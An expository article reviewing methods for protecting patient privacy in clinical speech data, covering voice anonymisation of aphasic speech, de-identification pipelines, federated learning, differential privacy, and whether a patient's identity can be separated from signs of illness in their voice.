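Aphasia is a language disorder, usually caused by a stroke, that can make it hard to find words or put sentences together. People with aphasia may break off and start again, or replace one sound with another, and ordinary speech recognisers transcribe their speech badly. Hofstetter and Baumann (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning*, tested whether anonymised recordings could improve transcription.

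One study used 909 recordings of 425 people from AphasiaBank, a research archive, with about 132 hours of speech left after the interviewers were removed. The researchers anonymised each utterance with the McAdams method, drawing a new α between 0.5 and 0.9 each time. They then fine-tuned (trained further) two copies of a speech recogniser that had been trained on audiobooks, one on the original recordings and the other on the anonymised ones. The test used 81 people whose speech neither copy had been trained on. The table gives the word error rates, and each fine-tuned copy was apparently tested on the same kind of speech it was fine-tuned on.

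| Test recordings | Recogniser trained on audiobooks only | Recogniser fine-tuned on aphasic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.8% | 42.0% |
| Anonymised | 87.2% | 51.4% |

Hofstetter and Baumann compare the 51.4% word error rate after fine-tuning on anonymised speech with the 62.8% a developer would get without any aphasic speech to train on. Fine-tuning on anonymised speech therefore removes about 11 errors in every 100 words, compared with about 21 for fine-tuning on the originals. The left-hand column covers the first use, in which a patient who disguised a recording before sending it to an ordinary recogniser would get a transcript with a word error rate of 87%.

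The study doesn't seem to test the combination a clinic most needs, a recogniser fine-tuned on anonymised speech and then used on a patient's own voice. This combination might do better than 51.4%, since natural speech is easier to recognise and the recogniser had already been trained on natural voices from the audiobooks, but fine-tuning could also have made it worse at natural speech. In the Parkinson's study, detectors trained on converted speech worked on patients' own voices for fixed sentences but did much worse on monologues.

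Stronger anonymisation caused more word errors. The extra errors grew by about two thirds when α fell from 0.9 to 0.7, and more than doubled when it fell from 0.7 to 0.5. A clinic might therefore prefer a mild setting, but there is little evidence that the McAdams method protects patients well. The equal error rate (EER) rose from 2.83% on the original recordings to 21.0% against an attacker unaware of the anonymisation, and to 15.3% against one who had also anonymised the comparison recordings. Hofstetter and Baumann did not try an informed attacker, which they acknowledge would be a stronger test. In the 2026 VoicePrivacy challenge, an informed attacker recognised healthy readers almost as easily after the McAdams method as before it.

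The low EERs may partly reflect how the test was set up. Of the 425 people, 260 had only one recording, so the verifier could match two parts of that recording by the sound of the room. Someone with a clip recorded elsewhere couldn't do this. It would still be unwise to publish the collection based on the 15.3% figure.

The training transcripts also determine what a recogniser is useful for. Hofstetter and Baumann kept fillers such as "uh" and words that speakers had broken off, but they replaced mispronounced words with the intended ones where the archive gave both, so one speaker's garbled attempt became "California". A recogniser trained this way could help people with aphasia to be understood, but a therapist who wanted to count sound errors would need different transcripts.

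### Names and stories in the words

That speaker was explaining a move to California with their daughter to recover. The study uses the sentence to illustrate how the transcripts were cleaned, but even with the voice anonymised, anyone who knows the family could recognise the story. Hofstetter and Baumann acknowledge that they did not address what people talk about.

Mopidevi, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *MedVidDeID*, built a pipeline that looks for identifying words in recordings of medical consultations. It also blurs the video. For the sound, it works in four steps:

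1. WhisperX, a speech recogniser, transcribes the conversation and notes when each word starts and ends.
2. PHIlter, a program that follows hand-written rules, marks names, dates, places and record numbers in the transcript. The team added local details such as the names of its own hospital's sites.
3. Another program replaces each marked stretch of sound with a tone, then randomly changes the pitch and timbre of the remaining speech without changing its speed.
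4. A person checks the result, and a second person corrects anything that got through.

The team chose a tone instead of silence because a silence between doctor and patient can itself be meaningful.

Mopidevi and colleagues tested the pipeline on 9.9 hours of simulated consultations. WhisperX had a word error rate of 18.4%, and about one word in 584 was an identifier the pipeline missed. The test had roughly 72,000 words, so the pipeline missed about 120, or 12 an hour. The rate sounds low because it is a share of all words, most of which were never identifying. If one word in 100 had been an identifier, the pipeline would have missed about 17% of the identifiers. The paper doesn't give the actual share of identifiers missed.

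Another of its figures is hard to reconcile with this one. In the stricter video setting, 39 of 40 recordings (97.5%) had no identifying information left when a person first checked them. Either nearly all the missed words came from the one remaining recording or the two figures count different things.

If WhisperX leaves out a surname or writes it as an ordinary word, PHIlter has nothing to mark, and the surname stays in the audio. This would happen much more often on aphasic speech, where even the fine-tuned recogniser had a word error rate of 42%. If a patient says "my sister Mar, Marg, Margaret", a program that removes "Margaret" may also leave the two false starts.

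People can do the checking instead. *Digital speech-based markers to advance prognosis in Alzheimer's disease* reports that trained language professionals at SpeechDx review every recording and replace identifying passages with a tone. Listening once to the planned 4,000 hours would take one person about two working years. One founder interviewed for *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups* said that their company has its transcribers remove identifying details and trains them once or twice a year.

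Removing identifying words from a recording also removes some of its most clinically informative moments. Many people with aphasia or early dementia have trouble retrieving proper names, so a clinician may want to study a patient's struggle to name a grandchild. Replacing the name with a tone of the same length preserves the timing of the sentence but hides whether the patient said the right name, a wrong one or only the first syllable. Dates can also be informative, because a patient who gives the wrong year may be confused. A clinic could keep a label such as "wrong name, second attempt" for each passage it removes, but someone would have to write the labels before deleting the sound.

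Even if every name is removed, details of the patient's life remain. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* shows, using synthetic records, that a few ordinary facts can be enough to single out a patient. Recordings may also mention or include relatives and carers, whose privacy Malo and colleagues count among the concerns.

The voice transformation in MedVidDeID made some voices robotic or childlike and added noise that could make them hard to follow. The team also warns that listeners may lose emotional cues.

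### What a trained model can reveal

Even if a clinic keeps its recordings and releases only a model trained on them, the model may disclose something about the patients. Networks often give more confident answers on recordings they trained on than on new ones. An attacker can use the difference to guess whether a particular person's recording was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If every speaker in the collection had dementia, correctly guessing that someone was included would reveal their diagnosis.

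An attacker who can see the gradients during training can learn much more. A gradient is the list of changes to the network's weights computed from one batch of recordings. The attacker starts with random noise and adjusts it until it would produce the same gradient. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2024), in *Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders*, tried this on one recording from a training set of German patients' speech and rebuilt its waveform almost perfectly. This shows that the attack is possible, but one recording can't show how often it would succeed. The attack also requires the gradients, which outsiders don't get from a finished model.

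If a model is trained on anonymised speech, an attacker can extract from it only what the anonymised recordings contained. That could include names, if the speakers' words still contain them.

### Sharing measurements or spectrograms

The clinic could release a few measurements for each recording, such as average pitch, the length of pauses and jitter. These reveal far less about a speaker than the audio does. But without the audio, later researchers can't listen for a sign that nobody measured, correct a faulty pitch estimate or apply a new pretrained network.

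Spectrograms keep more detail about the voice. The Bridge2AI-Voice team publishes them with every second time slice missing and shares the audio only with approved researchers. A spectrogram is close to the input that many speaker verifiers use, and Liu and colleagues' network nearly always recognised the speaker from a full one. The missing slices would confuse an ordinary verifier, but an attacker could remove every second slice from spectrograms of public speech and train a verifier on those. I expect this attack to work well, because the remaining slices still show the speaker's formants.

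Spectrograms also lose some signs of voice disorders. A 25-millisecond slice covers about three vocal-fold cycles of a man speaking at 120 hertz, so it blurs the cycle-to-cycle differences that jitter and shimmer measure. The data owner has to calculate jitter and shimmer from the audio beforehand.

### Letting researchers in instead of sending recordings out

SpeechDx, the planned Alzheimer's collection, keeps its participants' voices unaltered and restricts access to the recordings. It has enrolled 2,006 people in the United States, Australia and Spain. They record themselves on a tablet every three months for three years, describing pictures, retelling stories and answering open questions. When the study ends, the organisers will keep the encrypted recordings on a secure cloud platform, where researchers can use their own software and train models.

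Controlled access suits the data better than anonymisation would. Each participant will have about a dozen sessions, linked by a code to brain scans, blood tests and genetic data. An anonymiser would have to hide the participant's identity in every session, and it might remove the slow changes the study is meant to record. Controlled access preserves the voice and the links between sessions, but the recordings remain identifiable and patients have to trust the platform. A model trained on the platform could also leak information about patients if a researcher took it away, so the platform needs rules about what researchers can take out as well as who gets access.

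Other data owners share nothing or decide request by request. *Detecting CSF-validated Alzheimer's disease from spontaneous speech in German* states that consent terms and data protection law prevent its data from being made readily available. One startup founder worried about being partly responsible if a university leaked recordings the company had shared.

### Training at each hospital

In federated learning, the recordings stay where they are and the model travels. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and sends back the new weights, or the changes to them. A central server averages the results, usually giving larger hospitals more influence:

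new weight = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here n₁ is the number of recordings at the first hospital and w₁ is that hospital's value for one weight. If a hospital with 300 recordings gets 0.9 and one with 100 gets 0.5, the shared weight becomes 0.8. The server sends the averaged model back and the hospitals repeat the process.

*Artificial Intelligence and Digital Biomarkers for Early Detection and Monitoring*, a review, describes a Parkinson's study in which hospitals with speech in different languages used federated learning to train a shared model. The shared model outperformed the one each hospital had trained on its own. Federated learning is therefore useful even for hospitals that could never agree to pool their recordings.

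Averaging works less well when speakers differ a great deal, as people with dysarthria do. *Towards Personalized Federated Learning for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) gives more influence to participants whose models or speech resemble each other. To compare speech, each device sends a list of 1,024 numbers, averaged over time from a sample of the user's speech. The paper argues that nobody could easily reconstruct the words from this average. But speaker verifiers also pool speech over time to get a speaker vector, so the list may still reveal who the user is.

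The model updates shared in federated training can also leak personal information. In *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025), attackers used them to infer speakers' age, accent, emotions and whether they had dysarthria, all more accurately than by chance. Accent and age were among the easier attributes to infer. According to the paper, a speech disorder combined with the location of an internet connection could be enough to identify someone. When the shared model had been trained on a small, varied sample of accents before federated training began, the attack on those accents became much weaker.

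Unlike anonymisation, federated learning requires each hospital to have its own experts to label the recordings. Tomashenko and colleagues point out that outside annotators can't do this without hearing them. The experts at each hospital also have to grade in the same way as those elsewhere.

### Differential privacy

Adding noise during training can make it provably harder to learn about any one patient. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible outcomes S:

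P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

A smaller ε means that one record can change the outcome less, and δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails. The usual method changes each step of training in two ways. It first shortens any record's gradient that is longer than a limit C, so that no patient can pull the model too far:

clipped gradient = g × min(1, C / |g|)

With a clipping threshold of C = 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its length. The method then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients.

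Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues applied this to detectors of speech disorders. The German data came from 2,839 people, and the detector had to distinguish dysarthria, dysglossia, cleft lip and palate, and healthy speech. The Spanish data came from 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 without.

| Training | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| German disorders, no added noise | – | 99.10% |
| German disorders, differentially private | 7.51 | 95.26% |
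| Spanish Parkinson's, no added noise | – | 81.75% |
| Spanish Parkinson's, differentially private | 7.42 | 69.47% |
| Same, after pretraining on healthy English speech | 4.39 | 78.75% |

In German, the share of wrong answers rose about fivefold, from 0.9% to 4.7%, though the team describes the loss as small. The Spanish detector lost more because its dataset is small, so each patient makes up a larger part of it and takes relatively more noise to hide. Pretraining on 360 hours of audiobooks recovered most of the loss, and this stage needed no noise because the audiobooks are public.

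The paper also gives an accuracy for each German group, from 94.0% for cleft lip and palate to 96.2% for healthy speakers, and labels these as results without differential privacy. They average 95.3%, so they probably come from the model trained with differential privacy.

At ε = 7.51, the detector was at most about two points more accurate for women than for men in any group. At a much stricter ε of 0.87, the gap reached 6.5 points for dysarthria. The team was more concerned about age differences and recommends paying them more attention.

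Ignoring δ, ε = 7.51 allows the model to raise an attacker's odds that a given person was in the study by a factor of up to e^7.51, or about 1,800. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that a neighbour was in the study could in principle become 95% sure. Real attacks usually fall far short of such limits. When the team repeated its reconstruction attack on a model trained with ε below 10, the output no longer resembled the recording.

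The value of δ is a bigger weakness. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things*, a survey, advises keeping δ well below one divided by the number of records. The German detector was trained on 1,979 speakers, so with one record each, δ should be well below about 0.0005, but the team set it at 0.001. A method that published each patient's full record with a probability of 0.001 would also satisfy that δ, and would expose about two patients on average. The actual training didn't publish records this way, but the formal guarantee doesn't rule out that level of exposure.

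Hospitals can combine federated learning with differential privacy by adding noise to their model updates before sending them. In *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs*, Luque, López and Sant (2026) found that this can go wrong in models that join a speech network to a language model, because the updates of the two parts can differ in size by a factor of ten. Dividing one clipping limit among all the layers according to their number of weights can then ruin the training or greatly increase word errors.

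#### Differential privacy for the recordings themselves

A clinic could also apply differential privacy to the speech it releases. *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* compares adding noise to the speaker vector with picking a donor voice by a partly random rule. The noise began to protect less well only when ε exceeded about 2,600, which is too large for a meaningful guarantee. The team suspects that noise strong enough for a useful guarantee made the synthesiser break down. Picking a donor from a pool of 527 kept the EER at chance for every ε up to about 100, and the word error rate stayed below 8%.

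A clinic could therefore choose a very small ε, which gives a strict guarantee, and lose little, because the guarantee applies only to the speaker vector, the one thing besides the words that the system takes from the patient. The system transcribes the speech and has a synthesiser read the text in the donor's voice, so tremor, hoarseness and pauses are gone before the guarantee applies. The words pass through unprotected, and the team did not test an informed attacker.

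### Processing on the patient's own device

A clinic that only wants to run a system may not need to send the recording anywhere. *AS-ASR* (2025) presents a speech recogniser for people with aphasia, based on the smallest version of Whisper, that can run on a modest local device. Fine-tuning on a mixture of ordinary and aphasic speech reduced its word error rate on aphasic speech by more than 30%. If the recogniser ran in the patient's home, the audio could stay there, and only the transcript or a score would go to the clinic.

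Training the recogniser still required collecting aphasic speech. The developers also used GPT-4, a large language model, to tidy the training transcripts. A hospital that did the same with its own patients' transcripts might send their words to an outside company while building a private device.

Encryption is an option for models too large for a device. One approach multiplies the sound by a secret matrix Q before sending it to the cloud. The matrix is orthogonal, meaning that multiplying by Q and then by its transpose Qᵀ changes nothing. If the owner adjusts the model's first layer W with the same key, the two cancel out:

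(W × Qᵀ) × (Q × x) = W × x

The model gives the same answer as it would for the original audio, although the cloud never receives that audio. *Voice Privacy Preservation with Multiple Random Orthogonal Secret Keys* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the method, which used a single key, offered limited resistance to attackers trying to infer the words or the speaker and did not work with the main pretrained speech networks. The paper proposes using several keys.

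### Artificial patients

Developers could also train on synthetic speech. *AphaVoice* (2026) describes a synthesiser that imitates aphasia, with fillers, false starts and slips such as "depots" for "departs". When a speech recogniser transcribed the output, between 43% and 49% of its errors were missing words and only about 20% were added ones. Its developers take this as a sign that the synthesiser reproduces genuine aphasic patterns rather than noise. This evidence is indirect, and a speech therapist's judgement would be more convincing. A synthesiser trained on real patients' speech can also leak what it learned, and it won't produce symptoms absent from its training data.

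### The "privacy stack"

These measures protect against different threats, so there is a case for combining them. Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh, who led the German studies, sets out such a combination in *A privacy stack for speech-based AI in digital health*. ICT&Health's *Privacy rethink needed for AI using speech in healthcare* (2026) describes its three layers. The first changes the signal, using generative models to produce several versions of each recording that keep the clinical meaning but vary the voice. The second protects the model, with techniques such as differential privacy, and the third protects the infrastructure, with techniques such as federated learning.

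The argument for a second layer of protection is that anonymisation alone can distort signs of disease, leave traces of identity and add artefacts that help an attacker. The second layer would still give some protection if anonymisation failed. Under this proposal, researchers would also measure privacy and accuracy separately for groups such as people with rare diseases or speakers of less common languages, because an average could hide harm to them.

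The first layer depends on a generator that changes the voice while preserving signs of the illness, which is the hardest part to achieve. Producing several versions may even help an attacker, who could look for features they share. The patient's rhythm, for example, might stay the same even though the random voice changes from version to version.

The anonymiser would also reduce accuracy, and the noise would reduce it further. The German and Spanish results suggest that small patient datasets would lose the most. According to ICT&Health, the proposal is a framework and a research agenda, and the three layers have not been tested together. The proposal lists two open questions: how to measure privacy as human listeners experience it, and when the law should treat altered speech as de-identified. In ICT&Health's account, none of the layers addresses identifying details in what patients say,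 such as the name of their street.

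## The argument that identity and diagnosis cannot be separated

The first layer of the privacy stack needs a generator that changes a patient's voice but preserves the signs of illness. Some people who work with patients' voices doubt that anyone can build one.

*The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*, published in September 2026, draws on interviews with representatives of 11 companies between February and May 2025. The companies look for signs of conditions such as depression, Alzheimer's disease and diabetes in speech. A representative of a Canadian company that mainly studies diabetes said that a changed voice is useless. A representative of an American company that works on respiratory disease thought full anonymisation "might not be possible because the sample is a voice". The interviewers go further, arguing that the signal that carries the diagnosis also carries identity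 and that nobody can separate the two "without destroying the data".

Researchers tend to use a milder word than "inseparable". Franzreb and colleagues call Parkinson's information and speaker identity "entangled", citing a paper by Champion and colleagues on anonymisers in general, not on patients. They conclude that private detection of Parkinson's is viable, though entanglement makes it harder.

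Set out in steps, the argument for impossibility runs like this:

1. The signs of illness lie in the same features of speech as the speaker's identity.
2. Any recording that keeps those features lets a capable attacker recognise the speaker.
3. So no transformation can remove identity from a recording and keep its clinical meaning.

The interviews are weak evidence for this argument. They record what company representatives believe, and none of the published quotations describes a test of an anonymiser. The companies also have a motive to make the argument. One representative, explaining why the company did not share data, said in the same answer that a partner might leak it and that other researchers might overtake the company's work. The interviewers observe that privacy gives companies a respectable reason to withhold data they would rather keep anyway. The argument may still be right,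 so it needs testing step by step.

### Whether illness and identity share the same features

Timbre, pitch and timing all carry information about both identity and diagnosis, but two kinds of information in the same feature can still be separated. Suppose a man's pitch averages 120 hertz and wavers by 3% five times a second. Multiplying the whole pitch curve by 5/3 raises the average to 200 hertz and leaves the size and rate of the waver unchanged. This removes his usual pitch, which helps to identify him, and keeps the tremor, which a neurologist wants to hear.

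A defender of the argument can reply that a tremor also helps to identify the speaker. Bäckström points out that any lasting information can do this, even if it could never identify someone alone. A week-long sore throat won't help an attacker match a recording to a podcast from last year, but a tremor that lasts ten years may. This is a problem for the way engineers define their task. *Pinhole Effect on Linkability and Dispersion in Speaker Anonymization* (2025) describes anonymisation as removing the voice attributes that reveal identity and leaving everything else untouched. But an anonymiser should both remove a chronic tremor, to hide the speaker's identity, and keep it, for its clinical meaning.

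How much such a sign identifies someone depends on how much it differs between patients compared with how much it varies within one patient from day to day. If both kinds of variation follow normal distributions, one measurement reveals at most this many bits about who the patient is:

identifying information = ½ × log₂(1 + (b / w)²)

Here b is the spread between patients and w is the spread within one patient. If tremor rates differ three times as much between patients as within one, a measurement reveals about 1.7 bits about the patient's identity. If the two spreads are equal, it reveals half a bit. Doctors also follow the variation within a patient to see whether a drug is working, and that variation reveals the least about who the patient is.

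Removing identity may even help a detector. Yan (2026), in *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations*, trained a network to detect flare-ups of asthma and of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung condition, and to discard whatever revealed the speaker. Detection stayed as good as before or improved, presumably because differences between speakers had interfered with it. Franzreb and colleagues suspect something similar in their Parkinson's data, where detection was harder in the dataset whose speakers seemed more distinct, although two datasets are weak evidence.

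Yan's result concerns features inside a program, not a recording that a clinic could share. Bäckström also describes a known weakness of this kind of training. It shows only that one chosen adversary failed to extract the speaker's identity, and a better one might succeed.

### Whether keeping the features gives the speaker away

Results from the VoicePrivacy challenges support this step. *DiffAnon* (2026) reports that, across the editions so far, stronger anonymisation often damaged prosody and emotion, while keeping more of them raised the risk of recognition. This pattern describes only the systems that teams have built, and it has exceptions. The codec system with frame-level distillation kept more emotion than its predecessor and also had a slightly higher equal error rate (EER), which indicates stronger anonymisation.

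A more general test is to count how much information an attacker needs. The figures here are illustrative, not published results. Picking one person out of 1,000 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A severity score with four grades carries at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the grades are equally common, knowing the patient's grade cuts the list to 250. The score alone can't reveal who the patient is, however capable the attacker, so a clinic can release some clinical information without identifying the patient.

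Grades are rarely equally common, though. Bäckström measures a leak by the size of the group a person could belong to before and after it:

leak = log₂(people before / people after)

| Grade | Patients out of 1,000 | Leak for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no disorder) | 700 | 0.5 bits |
| 1 | 200 | 2.3 bits |
| 2 | 80 | 3.6 bits |
| 3 (severe) | 20 | 5.6 bits |

The average leak is 1.2 bits, but the 20 patients with severe disorders lose far more. The gap is wider for a rare diagnosis. If 1 person in 4,096 has a disease, learning that someone has it gives 12 bits about them, enough on average to leave a single candidate in a town of 4,096 people. Yet the average leak across the town is about 0.003 bits, because nearly everyone's answer is "no", which reveals almost nothing. This release would look almost perfectly safe under a privacy measure based on averages.

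Repeated visits also add identifying information. Five independent four-grade scores could carry 10 bits, but real scores from one patient resemble each other, so each new one adds less. Suppose a patient's grade stays the same in 80% of months and otherwise changes to one particular other grade. Each score after the first then adds about 0.7 bits, so twelve monthly scores carry about 10 bits, which is again enough in principle to pick one person out of 1,000.

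*Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* reports a similar effect with whole recordings. At one noise setting, giving the attacker five anonymised recordings of a speaker instead of one lowered the EER from about 40% to about 33%. The paper also describes a partial remedy, drawing one donor voice per patient and reusing it at every visit. The privacy guarantee then doesn't weaken as recordings accumulate, but anyone can tell that the recordings come from the same patient.

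These counts apply only if the attacker can match the information to a name. Twelve severity scores identify a patient only to someone who already knows that patient's scores from another source, such as a relative or an insurer. Timbre is more dangerous per bit because anyone with a voicemail from the patient can measure it.

### The privacy funnel

Engineers have a formal way to ask how much privacy a useful release must cost. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, consider a user who wants to share some data that is correlated with a private fact. The user releases an altered version of the data. The privacy funnel is the smallest possible leak about the private fact for a required amount of information about the data:

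minimise I(speaker; release), subject to I(recording; release) ≥ R

I(A; B) is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing A reveals about B on average. R is the amount of usefulness that the user requires. The original paper is not about speech, so "speaker" and "recording" are substitutions here.

Asoodeh and Calmon (2020), in *Bottleneck Problems*, prove what happens at both ends of the funnel. A user who releases nothing leaks nothing, and a user who releases everything leaks all that the data reveal about the private fact. In between, the leak has a floor:

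leak ≥ R − H(recording | speaker)

The last term is the amount of information in a recording that remains unknown even to someone who knows who is speaking. For example, a 16-bit recording might have ten bits that never change and identify one of 1,024 speakers, and six that vary freely from visit to visit. A clinic can release the six varying bits without revealing anything about the speaker's identity. If it needs to release nine bits, at least three must come from the fixed ten, which narrows the speakers to at most 128, and releasing all 16 identifies the patient.

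Asoodeh and Calmon also show that when there are more possible recordings than speakers, it is always possible to release some information without revealing anything about who is speaking. Speech easily meets that condition. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this information is medically interesting, but some of it might be. For example, if all patients are equally likely to improve or get worse between visits, an attacker who sees only the direction of change learns nothing about who they are.

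In the funnel, R counts information about the whole recording, which suits a clinic that wants to keep all clinical meaning for any future use. Such a clinic can't discard anything, because nobody knows where researchers will find the next sign of disease. R then rises to the full content of the recording, and the leak is complete. For this clinic the argument is right, almost by definition, and a better anonymiser couldn't change that. The Canadian company may be in the same position, since anyone still searching for signs of diabetes in speech can't list in advance the features they need.

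The conclusion doesn't follow for a clinic with one stated question. The release is then useful only for the information it gives about the answer, so it can consist of the answer alone. If the answer has four grades, it reveals at most two bits about the speaker's identity on average.

How much private information leaks can depend a good deal on the design. Makhdoumi and colleagues tested their method on US census records, treating age and income as private. For the same amount of useful information, they plotted the lowest and highest leaks their algorithms found, and warned that a careless design could land anywhere between them. The trade-off that *DiffAnon* describes may therefore partly reflect how teams have built anonymisers so far, and it doesn't establish the smallest possible leak.

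### Three imaginary releases

A program on the patient's phone could grade the hoarseness of each recording from 0 to 3, send the grade to the clinic and delete the recording. Franzreb and colleagues mention real systems that share only clinically relevant information from the user's device, and note that these systems are often hard to interpret and suited to one task.

The grade could also be sent as speech, since a defender of the argument might object that a grade alone isn't speech. A synthetic voice could read a fixed passage with one of four standard degrees of hoarseness. A doctor could then hear how hoarse the patient is, and the recording would carry no more than two bits of information. This is a roundabout way to send a number, but it removes identity and answers a clinical question, which contradicts the conclusion as worded. The doctor could not, however, check the grade or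 use the recording to answer any other question.

Even a bare score can leak identity. Bäckström notes that a single 32-bit number can encode about four billion identities. The leak beyond the intended message is at most the capacity of the channel minus the size of the message (the paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would make the leak negative). A two-bit grade sent as a 32-bit number therefore leaves up to 30 bits for other information, so the program should round the score to one of four values before sending it.

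Even if an anonymiser disguises the voice perfectly, a very rare diagnosis narrows down who the patient could be. One of the interviewed companies works on Friedreich's ataxia, a rare inherited disease that impairs coordination and speech. If a disorder affects 1 person in 4,096, a region of about four million people has some 1,000 patients. If the released data also include sex and age to within a decade, only around 60 of them match.

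This is the strongest case for inseparability, and better technology can't overcome it, because the identifying fact is the one the clinic wants to share. A vaguer label such as "movement disorder" would give 6 bits instead of 12 if 1 person in 64 had one, but a researcher who studies that particular disease couldn't use it. However, a typed record with the same diagnosis would narrow the search just as far, so the problem isn't specific to speech.

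Finally, suppose a synthesiser creates the voice of a man who never existed and gives it the patient's tremor rate, pause length, slurring, breathiness and loudness. A neurologist would reach the same judgement from this recording as from the patient's own. If each of these five signs varies three times as much between patients as within one, each gives about 1.7 bits of information about identity, or roughly 8 bits in total. That would narrow 1,000 candidates to about three, but a million only to about 3,000.

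So the synthetic patient can be anonymous in a large group but nearly recognisable in a small one. The estimate is probably too high for most illnesses, because signs that worsen together identify a person less than independent signs do, and the attacker would have to measure all five in another recording. Still, it shows why each extra clinical detail makes the patient easier to identify, even when no part of the original voice remains.

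### Whether anyone has proved a limit for speech

No published work appears to prove that an anonymiser that keeps a given amount of clinical information in speech must leak a given amount about the speaker. The privacy funnel's floor on leakage has the right form, but using it would require knowing how much patients' recordings vary between and within speakers, in every respect at once. Bäckström explains that speech doesn't follow an exact formula, so researchers have to choose a statistical model and estimate its parameters, and each step weakens the proof. Asoodeh and Calmon add that mutual information is hard to estimate from samples, and that the error of popular neural-network estimators can grow exponentially with the true value.

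Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfoShield*, claim to have found a "fundamental trade-off" for speech-based screening. They trained a depression detector on interviews with 118 Italian speakers while using such an estimator to suppress clues to age and gender. An attacker's accuracy at guessing gender from the features fell from 78% to 56%, close to chance, while the detector's F1 score fell from 0.834 to 0.784. But F1 scores varied by about 0.1 between test groups, twice the size of that drop, and hiding a speaker's age and gender isn't the same as hiding their identity.

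The claim rests on an inequality in which Z stands for the detector's features, X for the recording, Y for the depression label and s for the sensitive information:

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y) + I(X; s | Y) − I(Z; s)

Wu and colleagues read this bound as proof that reducing the leak, I(Z; s), limits how useful the features can be. As written, it implies the opposite, because a smaller leak raises the upper limit. The bound is also false in general. Suppose the recording is a single coin flip, and the depression label and the sensitive fact both equal that flip. Features that copy the flip hold one bit about depression, but the bound gives a maximum of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

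*DP-VOXLET* contains a sounder proof, but of something else. The anonymiser adds random noise to the speaker vector, and its developers derive a floor below which no attacker's EER can fall. Their definitions give

lowest possible EER = Φ(−μ / 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and a smaller μ means more noise. The paper puts the floor at around 35% for μ = 1, but the formula gives 31%. The table compares it with the EERs that the developers measured.

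| μ | Floor from the formula | Measured EER |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 34.0% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 37.3% |
| 0.5 | 40.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.2 | 46.0% | 39.2% |
| 0.1 | 48.0% | 41.2% |

In the last three rows, the attacker did better than the proof allows. The most likely reason is that the proof assumes the content the system copies from the recording holds no information about the speaker, which the developers call "impossible to prove". The test used audiobooks, whose readers can be identified by both words and rhythm. The proof may also understate how far apart two speaker vectors can be. If so, the floor for μ = 0.1 would drop to 46%. The measured figures are also uncertain because the test included few readers.

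Even if the floor held, it would only guarantee a minimum of privacy. Showing that identity and diagnosis cannot be separated requires a proof that privacy above some level always causes a loss of clinical meaning. *DP-VOXLET* was not designed to show that, and its developers did not test it on patients.

### Why separation may improve

No one has proven that identity and diagnosis are inseparable, so the failures so far are evidence only about particular designs. kNN-VC, for example, might keep more signs of Parkinson's if its pool of voices included tremulous ones. On each run, *DiffAnon* lets the user adjust how much of the original prosody to keep, instead of fixing the compromise during training.

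Luks and colleagues give further reasons for optimism. Researchers have found that some attributes of speech behave like directions in a network's internal description, so adding or subtracting a list of numbers can change an accent or turn one speech sound into another. Recent synthesisers can also reproduce laughter and breathing. If a tremor or a breathy voice had its own direction, an anonymiser could add it to any pseudo-speaker. Nobody has yet shown this for signs of disease, and Luks and colleagues concede that the separation is often imperfect in practice.

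The training data are also an obstacle. A network learns to separate identity from illness most easily when it has examples in which one changes while the other stays the same, but no patient has the same illness in two different voices. Artificial patients could provide such examples if their symptoms were realistic.

Progress of this kind would bring anonymisers closer to the minimum leakage set by the privacy funnel, but would not lower that minimum. A generator that copied one patient's tremor perfectly into a stranger's voice would also copy whatever made that tremor unlike anyone else's.
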